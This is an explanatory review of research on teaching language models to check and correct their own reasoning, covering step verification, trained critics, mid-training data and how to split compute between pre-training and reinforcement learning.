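Overall accuracy can hide whether a model rejects correct work or accepts wrong work. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured these two errors separately. They trained tiny models of 1 to 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku, where a program can check every step. After pre-training and SFT on worked solutions, the models went through another round of SFT to learn to mark each step as right or wrong. They could then retry any step they had marked wrong.

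Learning to mark steps made some models much better at solving problems, even when they did no checking during the test. On multiplication problems whose larger number had six to eight digits, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 52.7% and the middle one's from 37.3% to 56.9%, while the largest did not improve. The repetition of worked solutions in the extra round of SFT is unlikely to explain these gains by itself, because another copy of the smallest model saw the same solutions with more detailed marks and reached only 2.2%. Those marks were probably too complex for it to learn.

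The researchers then applied GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. The middle model had the following results on the same problems.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, with retries | 62.2% | 77.0% |
| Right steps rejected | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong steps accepted | 2.4% | 55.5% |

RL made this model a better solver but a far worse detector of errors. This trade-off makes sense under an outcome reward, because each wrongly rejected step uses up part of a limited number of attempts, and a model that chooses better steps has fewer errors to catch. The same thing happened in most of the other tests. Wrongful acceptances rose in 20 of the 25 cases where wrongful rejections fell by more than five points.

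Yu and colleagues also let the model choose whether to check a step, but they replaced its verdicts with those of a program that made errors at a fixed rate. When the program marked 10% of correct steps as wrong, the model learned to check about 60% of its steps. When the program marked 40% of them as wrong, the model stopped checking altogether. RL taught the model whether checking was worthwhile, which fits the view that RL selects among existing habits.

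Larger models do not always lose their ability to detect errors. Zhao and colleagues' RL-trained model still rejected many of its wrong multiplications, and RL made Olmo 3 better at noticing planted errors. An outcome reward can therefore improve checking, but not reliably.

### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Rewarding only the verdict ignores the reasons behind it. A critique gets full reward even if it rejects a wrong solution on mistaken grounds or approves one that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives an example of such a solution, which contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the right answer, 45. Rewarding correct steps would avoid this problem, but only where a program can check the steps.

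Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, try to teach a model to find the errors in its own solutions. This is difficult because a false assumption that seems plausible to a model while it solves a problem will probably still seem plausible when it checks its work. The model therefore cannot write the criticism it would need to learn from.

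They get around this by giving the model a reference solution. The model can then find the flaw by comparing two solutions, which is easier than solving the problem. The model with the reference acts as a teacher for a copy that is given only the problem and the attempt. The copy generates its own feedback, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. An additional reward, as in RISE, encourages correct verdicts. After training, the copy works without reference solutions.

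In one test problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. The correct answer is 1347, because the later of the first 2,020 terms stay in the running average longer and so count for more. The solver answered 1010, the plain average of those terms rounded down. The untrained checker accepted this answer. The trained checker rejected it and identified the mistaken assumption, but did not explain how to find the limit. The trained checker's feedback is also sometimes unsound. In another example, it calls an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then gives 140 hours as the correct time.

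The researchers ran the checker and solver, both versions of Qwen3-8B, in a loop, with the solver revising its answer after each rejection for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that the solver had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, the trained checker about doubled final accuracy compared with an untrained one, but only to 5.5%. On problems the solver had answered correctly less than a fifth of the time, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 27.4%.

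The gains on science questions were much larger. On the hardest group, the solver alone got 1.5% right. An untrained checker raised this to 2.1%, and the trained checker to 21.0%. On questions with only a few possible answers, part of such a gain could come from elimination, since each rejection prompts the solver to try another answer.

Rewarding verdicts alone helped only slightly on the mathematics problems, and SFT on the teacher's feedback did not help. According to Wu and Raghunathan, SFT failed because the copy learned to continue the teacher's text and went astray when it had to continue its own. A similar failure of SFT led to SCoRe. However, the successful method relied mainly on imitating a better-informed teacher, so the benefit of learning from a model's own output does not depend on RL.

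To measure the effect of the checker's feedback separately from its verdicts, the researchers replaced the verdicts with perfect ones. On the easier group of mathematics problems, an untrained checker's feedback on where the error lay raised accuracy by 5.2 points over simply telling the solver that it was wrong, and a trained checker's feedback added another 3.2 points.

### Gains that remain without the checker

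Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside the loop. They started with a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary RL and rewarded it for its final answer after feedback and revision. Its first attempts, made with no checker present, also improved, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group of problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RL brought no improvement.

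Practice at revising wrong answers was enough to produce most of this gain, even without the trained checker. Across both groups, 23.7% of first attempts were right before training in the loop. After training, 31.2% were right when the trained checker had given the feedback, and 29.8% when the solver had criticised itself and never learned from a reference solution. The trained checker made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

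The loop still rewarded only the final answer, but the task changed because feedback on a failed attempt gave the solver another chance to earn the reward.

### Checks that run code

A programming agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) can check its work by running a program instead of relying on its own judgement. Wrong output can reveal a mistake that the agent might have missed by reasoning alone.

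Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 programming tasks. In each task, a working function had been removed from an existing project, and the model had to write it again. The reward was 1 if the result passed hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The model got no reward for checking its code, but because it could not see the tests, it had to run its own checks to find out whether the code worked.

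During RL, the number of different verification commands the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per attempt. It also rose on three outside benchmarks, though on one only from 0.93 to 0.99. Some of the increase may reflect the agent doing more of everything, since its searches and file reads before its first edit rose even faster, from 27.2 to 40.1.

Among attempts at the same task and stage of training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The checks may have caught errors, or the agent may have written more of them when it already understood the task. The researchers counted the commands the agent ran but not the errors it repaired, so the count doesn't show which explanation is right. Still, an outcome reward seems more likely to encourage useful checking when the checks give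 reliable results, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment with marks of controlled quality.

### The reward or the stage of training?

In the RISE experiment, both versions of each model started from the same weights and trained on the same problems at the same stage. Adding a reward for verdicts to one version improved its judgement on MATH-500 by 8 to 22 points. Yu and colleagues' tiny models learned to mark steps through SFT, then most often got worse at catching wrong steps under RL that rewarded only answers. What the training rewards or labels may therefore matter more for checking than the stage at which it happens.

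None of these experiments taught verification during pre-training, so they cannot confirm that. A fair comparison would require two copies of a model, one trained during pre-training on solutions marked correct or incorrect and the other trained on the same solutions afterward. It would then measure how often each copy accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

Pre-training would have a disadvantage in such a comparison because a model can't judge its own answers until it can attempt problems, so the solutions would have to come from another model or an earlier checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tried something similar within RL by having their model practice checking solutions from a separate model trained only to solve problems. Their model solved problems as well as before but became clearly worse at judging its own answers.

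## Can a missing skill be supplied between pre-training and reinforcement learning?

If a model still has a weakness after RL, its developers can go back to the base model, train it on more text and run the same RL again. Some researchers chose text full of checking and correction, as Gandhi and colleagues did with 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematics. Others mainly added mathematics, code and science, so any examples of correction came only from the worked solutions. Both approaches have raised accuracy after RL, but the second provides little evidence about whether a model can learn to correct its reasoning this way.

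### Phrases that mark failure

Wang and Chen started from a model's own failures. They trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with GRPO on GSM8K problems and searched its answers for phrases that predicted a wrong result. They kept reasonably common phrases of three to six tokens, then ranked them by how often the answers containing them were right.

Many of the worst phrases were about mistakes, including "Let's recheck" (with a success rate of 5.6%), "there's a mistake" (6.2%) and "which is incorrect" (3.9%). Stronger models instead failed at particular operations. Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A" in 56 answers and got all of them wrong. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B got all 212 answers wrong when it tried to "use Coulomb's" law.

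OLMo 2's mid-training data contained plenty of text about mistakes. A typical failure phrase matched about 57,000 documents, while phrases that predicted success, such as "pizza is cut into", matched about 950. Wang and Chen conclude that the model had learned to write "let's recheck" but not what to do next.

### Why RL does little for these answers

RL can teach a model how to continue after "Let's recheck" only from answers in which the model writes that phrase. Over roughly the last 60 steps of training, the model produced about 156,000 answers. The phrase appeared in 591 of them, and only about 33 of those were right, so RL had very few successes to reinforce.

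The model could at least learn from the failures to avoid the phrase, but only on questions where another of the five sampled answers was right. Of the questions where the model wrote one of a wider set of 66 failure phrases, only 46% also had a right answer among the five.

Accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2% to 47% during RL, while the share of answers containing a failure phrase stayed between 5% and 7%. Those answers succeeded more often as training went on, but only in line with the model's overall improvement.

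### Adding text that contains the phrases

Wang and Chen then searched OLMo 2's own training text for failure phrases. For the GSM8K experiment, the phrases were "let's correct", "still incorrect", "solve it correctly" and "wait". They extracted about 2,000 tokens around each match, 35 million in total. They continued pre-training on this text and repeated the RL with the same settings. A control model received the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral terms such as "first" and "step 1".

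The table shows accuracy after RL in some of their comparisons. The mixed questions cover mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

| Model and RL problems | No added text | Neutral text | Failure-phrase text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B before mid-training, GSM8K | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B after mid-training, GSM8K | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B after mid-training, mixed questions | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
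| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.5% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed questions | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

The failure-phrase text beat the neutral text in 10 of 11 settings. The best-supported gain over the neutral text is 2.0 points on GSM8K, averaged over three RL runs, when the researchers added the text before mid-training. Part of that gain arose because the neutral text lowered accuracy. The failure-phrase text raised accuracy by 0.8 points compared with adding no text, which is within the normal variation between runs.

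The choice of text also mattered less after mid-training. On GSM8K, 35 million tokens from a curated collection of mathematical web pages did as well as the failure-phrase text, at 60.7%. Adding a billion retrieved tokens before mid-training reduced accuracy after RL to 33.4%.

### More rechecking, but hardly better

After training on the retrieved text, the OLMo 2 model wrote "Let's recheck" in 2,166 answers instead of 591, but its success rate in those answers rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Across 16 failure phrases, mostly about mistakes or impossible results, the success rate fell from 9.6% to 8.6%. After training on neutral text instead, it rose to 13.1%. The gain in overall accuracy therefore does not seem to come from better correction.

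One possible reason is that the retrieved passages often mentioned a mistake without correcting it. Wang and Chen compared passages that included a complete correction with passages that had only the phrase. After RL, the models averaged 60.1% on GSM8K with the corrections and 60.6% with only the phrase, over two runs each. The corrections gave no visible advantage, but a test this small could easily miss a modest one.

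Qwen3-4B improved much more on some of the missing operations. After training on added text, it wrote "the inverse of A" in 2,219 answers and got about half of them right. Wang and Chen suggest that a model can learn an operation from text because the operation has a definite procedure, whereas a recheck helps only if the model can tell what went wrong in that particular solution. This is a plausible reason why general text about mistakes might not teach correction. But the evidence on operations is mixed too. When they used Qwen3-4B's own failure phrases to retrieve text, its average success rate in answers containing those phrases fell from 41% to 37% with one set of phrases and from 37% to 32% with another.

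### Many ways to solve one problem

A base model may need a wider choice of methods rather than examples of correction. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve about 7,100 GSM8K questions in up to 64 ways each. The prompts described strategies from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler ones. The researchers kept the solutions with correct answers, trained the same model on them, and then applied GRPO. They call the training on these solutions mid-training, though it is a form of SFT on a model that already followed instructions.

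They give a mathematical reason why variety should help. A single RL update changes a token's probability by an amount that depends on how certain the model already was. If the model gives the sampled token a probability of $1-\epsilon$, the change is roughly $\eta A\,\epsilon^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. If it divides nearly all the probability equally among $N$ tokens, the change is roughly

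$$\eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The change is $0.0001\,\eta A$ for a model that assigns 99% probability to the next token, and 2,500 times as large, $0.25\,\eta A$, for a model that is evenly split between two tokens. A reward can therefore shift a model's choice of method much more easily if the model assigns substantial probability to several methods.

On six sets of competition mathematics problems, RL alone lowered the original model's average pass@64 from 46.3% to 44.2%. A model first trained on 16 solutions per question scored 47.7% before RL and 48.1% afterwards, so the varied solutions seem to have prevented the narrowing that RL usually causes. The variety of solutions also mattered more than the number of questions. With 7,408 training examples in each case, 16 solutions to each of 463 questions prepared the model better than one solution to each of 7,408 questions.

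However, the solutions had to be correct. When the researchers prepared the model with solutions that used the same strategies but reached wrong answers, it did worse on all six tests after RL than it did without preparation. Gandhi and colleagues had found that wrong solutions worked as well as right ones on Countdown, perhaps because Llama only needed to learn a habit for that task. A model that imitates wrong solutions to word problems may learn faulty reasoning along with the strategy. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

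### Preparing Llama with mathematics

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Qwen on ordinary mathematics problems. Under the same GRPO training, Qwen2.5-3B improved steadily, while Llama-3.2-3B gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, which is a more basic problem than failing to check its work.

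The researchers trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before RL. Using MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains after RL, while using FineMath-4plus led to only small gains, and Llama still repeated itself. The quality of the text therefore mattered as well as its subject.

Next, they replaced a tenth of the text with long worked solutions, which can include reflection and backtracking. This further raised accuracy after RL but made training unstable, and accuracy dropped suddenly as answers grew longer. Raising the limit on answer length in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, kept training stable for 400 steps.

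In the final recipe, a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion tokens that included long worked solutions, short ones or both. After RL, the version trained on long solutions matched Qwen2.5-3B. The versions trained on short solutions or a mixture were only slightly behind, so long solutions, with their room for rechecking, can explain only a small part of Llama's improvement.

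Test scores before RL did not predict which version would do best. On MATH-500, the model trained on short solutions scored 31.4% before RL, and the one trained on long solutions scored 25.8%. Checkpoints trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens of mathematics scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. Evidently, ordinary tests don't fully measure how well a base model is prepared for RL.

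The full recipe used about 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues were trying to improve Llama's mathematics in general, whereas Gandhi and colleagues needed to teach it habits for a single number game.

### Mathematics, code and science across several models

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM (2026) found large gains with less text. They trained seven base models on about 27 billion tokens each, using a mix of general web pages and material in mathematics, code and science, including worked solutions. For three of the models, they tested several combinations of mid-training text and RL problems. The table gives the best result for each model, averaged over mathematics, code and science tests.

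| Model | Base model | After mid-training | After mid-training and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

Mid-training added roughly 14 to 18 points and RL a further 8 to 12. The choice of text for mid-training mattered more than the choice of problems for RL. For example, two versions of Granite received RL on the same mathematics and code problems. The version mid-trained only on mathematics and code scored 35.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the version whose mid-training also included science scored 52.9%. Changing the RL problems usually moved the overall average by less than two points.

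In Granite, mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights by at least 1%, while RL changed only about 4% by that much. This fits the view that RL selectively adjusts abilities the model already has, but the size of a weight change does not show what the model learned.

These scores measure the number of problems solved. The worked solutions may have contained corrections, but no version of the experiment removed only the corrections, so their effect on the scores is unknown.

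### Reasoning text from the start of pre-training

Developers could also add such material earlier. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. They trained one model only on general text. For the others, a fifth of the text was questions with worked answers, drawn from a small collection of long solutions, a much larger and more varied collection of mostly short ones, or both. All the models then received SFT on the long solutions.

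| Worked answers in pre-training | Average score before SFT | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, then twice as much SFT | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Long solutions | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Varied, mostly short solutions | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The scores fall after SFT because the researchers used harder tests at that point.

Even with twice as much SFT, the model pre-trained without worked answers did not catch up with the weakest of the models pre-trained with them. The researchers conclude that later training cannot fully replace reasoning text in pre-training. But the other models had received 200 billion tokens of worked answers before SFT, while the doubled SFT supplied only about 100 billion. The original SFT used 4.8 million examples averaging more than 10,000 tokens, or roughly 50 billion tokens in total. As with retry data, the experiment does not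 separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

The results also suggest that most of the benefit came from something other than correction. The long solutions had the most room for rechecking but helped least on their own. The varied collection helped far more, although its answers averaged only about 550 tokens. Adding the long solutions to the varied collection made no difference to the score before SFT, but the score after SFT was about four points higher, so the long solutions may have prepared the model to learn from similar ones later.

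### A head start or a larger gain from RL?

After Akter and colleagues applied GRPO, the model with no worked answers in pre-training averaged 37.9 and the one with both kinds averaged 56.7. They conclude that the advantage of early reasoning text grows at every stage, including RL.

Their scores on individual tests don't support that conclusion for RL. Before RL, the two models averaged 36.1 and 56.9 on the same eight tests. RL added about two points to the weaker model and nothing to the stronger one, narrowing the gap from 20.8 points to 18.7. The paper reports a smaller gap after SFT, 9.3 points, because that figure is an average over several kinds of pre-training and SFT data.

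In a study of programming agents, Singhal and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 20 steps of GRPO, one with 100 billion tokens of prior mid-training and one without. Before RL, the version with mid-training led by 63.2% to 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified. After RL, it led by 63.0% to 60.4%. They point out that this single short run shows only that the lead lasted through the start of RL, not that mid-training increased what RL could add.

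About a tenth of their mid-training data consisted of the agent logs mentioned earlier, which made it closer to examples of correction than most mid-training data. In an earlier comparison after SFT, mid-training without these logs raised the SWE-bench Verified score only from 59.7% to 60.5%, while mid-training with them raised it to 63.5%. The logs also taught the model to use tools over many steps, so learning to recover from mistakes may account for only part of the gain.

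The same distinction changes how some of the *PRISM* results should be interpreted. In mathematics, the Granite base model was 40 points behind the mid-trained version before Runwal and colleagues applied RL to each, and about 37 points behind afterwards. RL added five or six points to the base model and about three to the mid-trained one. The two models also gained similar amounts from RL in science, and the mid-trained model clearly gained more only in code.

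The results for LLaMA and Mistral are better evidence that mid-training can make RL more effective. RL lowered these models' scores on GPQA-Diamond when applied directly to the base models, but raised them by 15 to 18 points after mid-training that included science. Similarly, RL did little for the repetitive Llama model in *OctoThinker* until the model had learned more mathematics.

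## When should reinforcement learning begin, and how much should it get?

Developers usually start RL only after pre-training, mid-training and SFT. They could start it earlier, on a partly trained model, mix it with text prediction, or give it a larger share of the compute. These choices matter for self-correction because they determine how much practice a model gets on its own mistakes, and how capable it is when that practice starts. Most of the evidence, however, is about how well models solve problems rather than how well they correct themselves.

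### Reinforcement learning on a half-trained model

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, researchers at Harvard trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They then trained copies of each checkpoint with RL alone (using GRPO), SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL. All the copies trained on the same GSM8K-style questions until accuracy levelled off.

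RL helped surprisingly early. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, a fifth of what a common rule recommends for a model of this size, the checkpoint solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, and RL raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, even though it gave the model no worked solutions to imitate.

The 18% comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed while others succeeded, though only the random seed differed. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, pass@1 hardly rose and pass@32 fell. A developer could not have spotted the failure from the training reward, which followed almost the same curve as in a successful run.

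The match with SFT also depended on how many solutions the model imitated. The researchers normally used one per question. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per question, SFT followed by RL had the highest pass@1, and SFT alone had the highest pass@8 and pass@32. But SFT lowered the model's scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged.

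### Does sharpening come from SFT?

When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, the usual sign of sharpening. When RL started directly from a checkpoint, both rose. The researchers conclude that sharpening comes largely from the SFT before RL. They suggest that a model has little left to discover once it has imitated solutions to the same questions.

A simpler explanation is that whether RL seems to expand a model's abilities or only sharpen them may depend on where the measurement starts. From 10 billion tokens, RL alone and SFT followed by RL ended at about the same pass@32. SFT had already raised pass@32 a great deal before RL began, so RL had less to add. Without SFT, RL produced the gain itself.

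Sharpening does not always require a separate SFT stage either. Yue and colleagues found it in base models, although they allowed up to 1,024 attempts and the Harvard team allowed only 32. Those base models may also have seen many worked solutions in pre-training.

The Harvard team also tried running SFT and RL together. At each step, they calculated an SFT update and an RL update from the same weights and applied the average. Among the methods that used one solution per question, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint, but its pass@1 was lower than that of SFT or RL alone.

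### Targeted text or a larger model

RL alone was less successful on the competition problems in MATH, where it stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pre-training. To try to close this gap, the researchers pre-trained another one-billion-parameter model with about 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning, and a four-billion-parameter model on the original 50 billion tokens.

The larger model scored higher than the original small one both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. With the extra mathematics text in pre-training, the small model gained much more from RL than before, enough to match SFT. SFT followed by RL still did better, though by a smaller margin. The extra text increased pre-training compute by about 20%, while using the larger model quadrupled it.

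Some of the added text was worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so part of the benefit may have come from training on problems similar to those in the test. The result still agrees with *PRISM*, in which the choice of mid-training text mattered more than the choice of RL problems.

### Dividing a fixed budget in chess

The Harvard experiment did not limit how much computing RL could use. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between pre-training and RL. They used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move.

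One study pre-trained models on human chess games, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach them to write out several possible lines of play before choosing a move. It then applied reinforcement learning (RL) on chess puzzles, using GRPO with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. The main results come from 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters.

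For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% when total compute was small to 32% when it was large. With little compute, the model gained more from extra pre-training, because RL works poorly when it starts from a weak model. As further pre-training brought smaller improvements, RL became the better use of additional compute.

This applies when the model gets a single attempt at each puzzle. In the larger models, RL barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, while additional pre-training often helped more. A developer who plans to sample many answers and pick the best would therefore have less reason to shift compute from pre-training to RL.

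### A formula for what RL will achieve

Shen and colleagues found that they could predict the result of RL from the model's pre-training. Their formula is

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

$R$ is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves in one attempt after RL, and $C$ is the number of calculations used for RL. $L$ is the pre-training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts moves in human games it has not seen. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens.

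The first term, $f(L)$, is the predicted score after a reference amount of RL, $C_{\text{ref}} = 10^{20}$ calculations. The researchers' fitted version is approximately

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

A model with a loss of 0.55 should solve about 14% of the puzzles after that much RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 should solve about 24%. Small improvements in predicting human moves therefore go with large differences in the share of puzzles solved after RL.

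The second term describes how much more RL helps. If $g$ is 0.04, for example, ten times as much RL adds four percentage points. $g$ rises mainly with the amount of pre-training text and less with model size. When the researchers refitted the formula on different subsets of their models, ten times as much text raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

To test the formula, they left out each run in turn and predicted it from the others. The typical error was about two percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error rose to nearly five points, so the formula is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it.

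It also cannot hold for unlimited RL, because its predictions would eventually exceed 100%. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough for their performance to start levelling off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss. In this setting, extra RL could not fully make up for weak pre-training.

The researchers also used the formula to estimate the best split for models of different sizes. RL's estimated best share rose from about 20% of compute for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These figures are approximate, because a fairly wide range of splits gave almost the same predicted score.

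### Good moves found and bad moves reinforced

Chess also lets researchers see which choices RL changes. Shen and colleagues calculated the probability that one of their models gave to every legal move, before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a right move that was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a right move into the top three from a probability below 5%. But it also more often raised the probability of the wrong move the model ranked highest, while the right move stayed outside the top three.

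In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the right one remained unlikely. During 750 steps of RL, the right move became the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial probability.

Uniform sharpening, which raises every probability to the same power, explained at most 17% of these changes after 750 steps. RL sharpened the model on average, but by very different amounts at different positions.

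The mixture helps explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays level. Some puzzles become solvable, but on others the model gives a wrong move more probability and is less likely to try the right one in 16 attempts. A habit of checking might reduce the second effect if it led the model to reconsider its most likely move, but Shen and colleagues did not test that.

They did test whether the formula's main pattern appears in language. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and applied SFT and then RL to 14 checkpoints. Checkpoints with more pre-training again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. The experiment used only one model size, so loss fell as tokens rose, and the researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. They also did not look for the best division of a fixed budget, so the finding about RL's share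 still comes from chess.

### Why an early start can look both good and bad

Shen and colleagues report that RL gains little when it starts too early, whereas the Harvard team found that it worked after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. The results differ mostly because the teams accounted for compute differently. The Harvard team ran RL until it stopped helping and compared the result with the checkpoint's own starting score. By that standard, going from 2% to 18% is a great success. In their chess study, Shen and colleagues treated compute used for RL as compute that could have gone to pre-training.

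The Harvard team made ten passes through about 80,000 questions, sampling 32 answers per question each time, for a total of nearly 26 million answers. As estimated earlier, each token takes about 5/3 as much compute in RL as in ordinary training. If the answers averaged 200 tokens, the RL run would have used roughly as much compute as pre-training on 8.5 billion tokens, more than twice the pre-training that came before it. With that compute, the team could instead have continued pre-training the checkpoint past 12 billion tokens, beyond the point where RL became reliable.

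Starting reinforcement learning early would take less computing if the model sampled fewer answers per question. In a separate test, the Harvard team found that sampling 5 answers per question led to about the same final accuracy as sampling 64, with much less computing. This held even on questions that the model rarely solved.

The studies also differ in their use of SFT. The chess study ran RL only after SFT, and the nearly flat pass@16 of its larger models resembles what the Harvard team saw when SFT came first. Neither team tested direct RL under a fixed budget. The results are compatible if RL can start early but is usually a poor use of compute until the model has a reasonable chance of success.

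### Rewarding a model for predicting the next token

A more radical option is to use RL on the pre-training text itself. Ordinary text has no answer key, so *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats the next token as the answer. The model reads part of a text, writes out its reasoning and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the real text and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each position.

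The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and their solutions, using only positions where a smaller model was uncertain about the next token. On the hardest positions in new text, the trained model predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly after reasoning. The original model predicted 20.4% correctly without reasoning and only 1.4% after reasoning. The trained model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

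Despite the method's name, the original model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and was not a base model, so the experiment does not show that this training could replace ordinary pre-training. It is also weak evidence about whether the training prepares a model for later RL. After RL on 256 further problems, the trained model scored 58.3% and the original 52.7%, but this 5.6-point lead was close to the 5.1-point lead it had before that RL, and the test had only 200 questions.

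Reinforcement learning uses far more compute per training token than ordinary pre-training. In 1,000 steps, the model trained on about 256,000 positions and generated at least two million pieces of reasoning, each up to 8,192 tokens long. In the Harvard experiment, a single step of ordinary pre-training covered about eight times as many positions.

### Rewarding a useful thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that also gives credit for partial progress. It measures how much a written thought improves the model's prediction of the next token:

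$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the real next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $c$ is the thought. The first term is the log-probability that the current model assigns to $x_t$ after writing the thought. The second is the log-probability assigned to $x_t$, without first writing a thought, by a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights.

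Suppose a text reads "17 × 6 =" and continues with "102". Without a thought, the averaged model gives 102 a 10% probability. If the current model first works out 60 + 42, it might give 102 a 40% probability, for a reward of $\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 1.39$. A thought with an addition error might lower the probability to 5%, for a reward of $\ln(0.05/0.1) \approx -0.69$. As in GRPO, training makes the first thought more likely and the second less likely.

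This reward could encourage self-correction within a thought. If the model makes the slip, notices it and recalculates, it will predict 102 better than if it had left the slip uncorrected. But the reward depends on matching the text, whether or not the text is right. If the author wrote 112 and never corrected it, a thought that reaches 102 gets a lower reward than one that reproduces the mistake.

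The reward can apply to every token, but the researchers chose one token at random from each document and sampled 16 thoughts for it, of up to 2,048 tokens each. They estimate that RLP on 170 million tokens of text used as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion, or about 35 times as much per token.

Even so, RLP scored higher than ordinary training when both used the same amount of computing. A base model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 34.2% on mathematics and science tests. Ordinary training on 6 billion tokens raised this to 38.0%, and RLP on 170 million tokens of the same data raised it to 43.4%. The model also improved when RLP used ordinary web pages, averaging 42.1%. With equal computing, RLP scored 42.9% and Dong and colleagues' method scored 35.7%, though Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran that comparison themselves, on a much smaller model than Dong and colleagues had used.

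### Training with a judge

Matching the original text is a poor goal if that text is false, unsafe or badly written. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a finished model to judge what the new model writes, a method called Self-Improving Pretraining.

The system divides a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The candidates for those tokens are the original text, a rewrite by the finished model, and up to 16 continuations from the model in training. The finished model judges them for quality, safety or factual accuracy. Training then makes the best candidate more likely and the worst less likely. Early on, the original or rewritten text is usually judged best, but continuations from the model in training are chosen more often as it improves.

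The researchers applied this method to a pre-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table compares the method with ordinary continued pre-training. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's text to the original pre-trained model's.

| Goal of training | Measure | Before | Ordinary training | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | quality score | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
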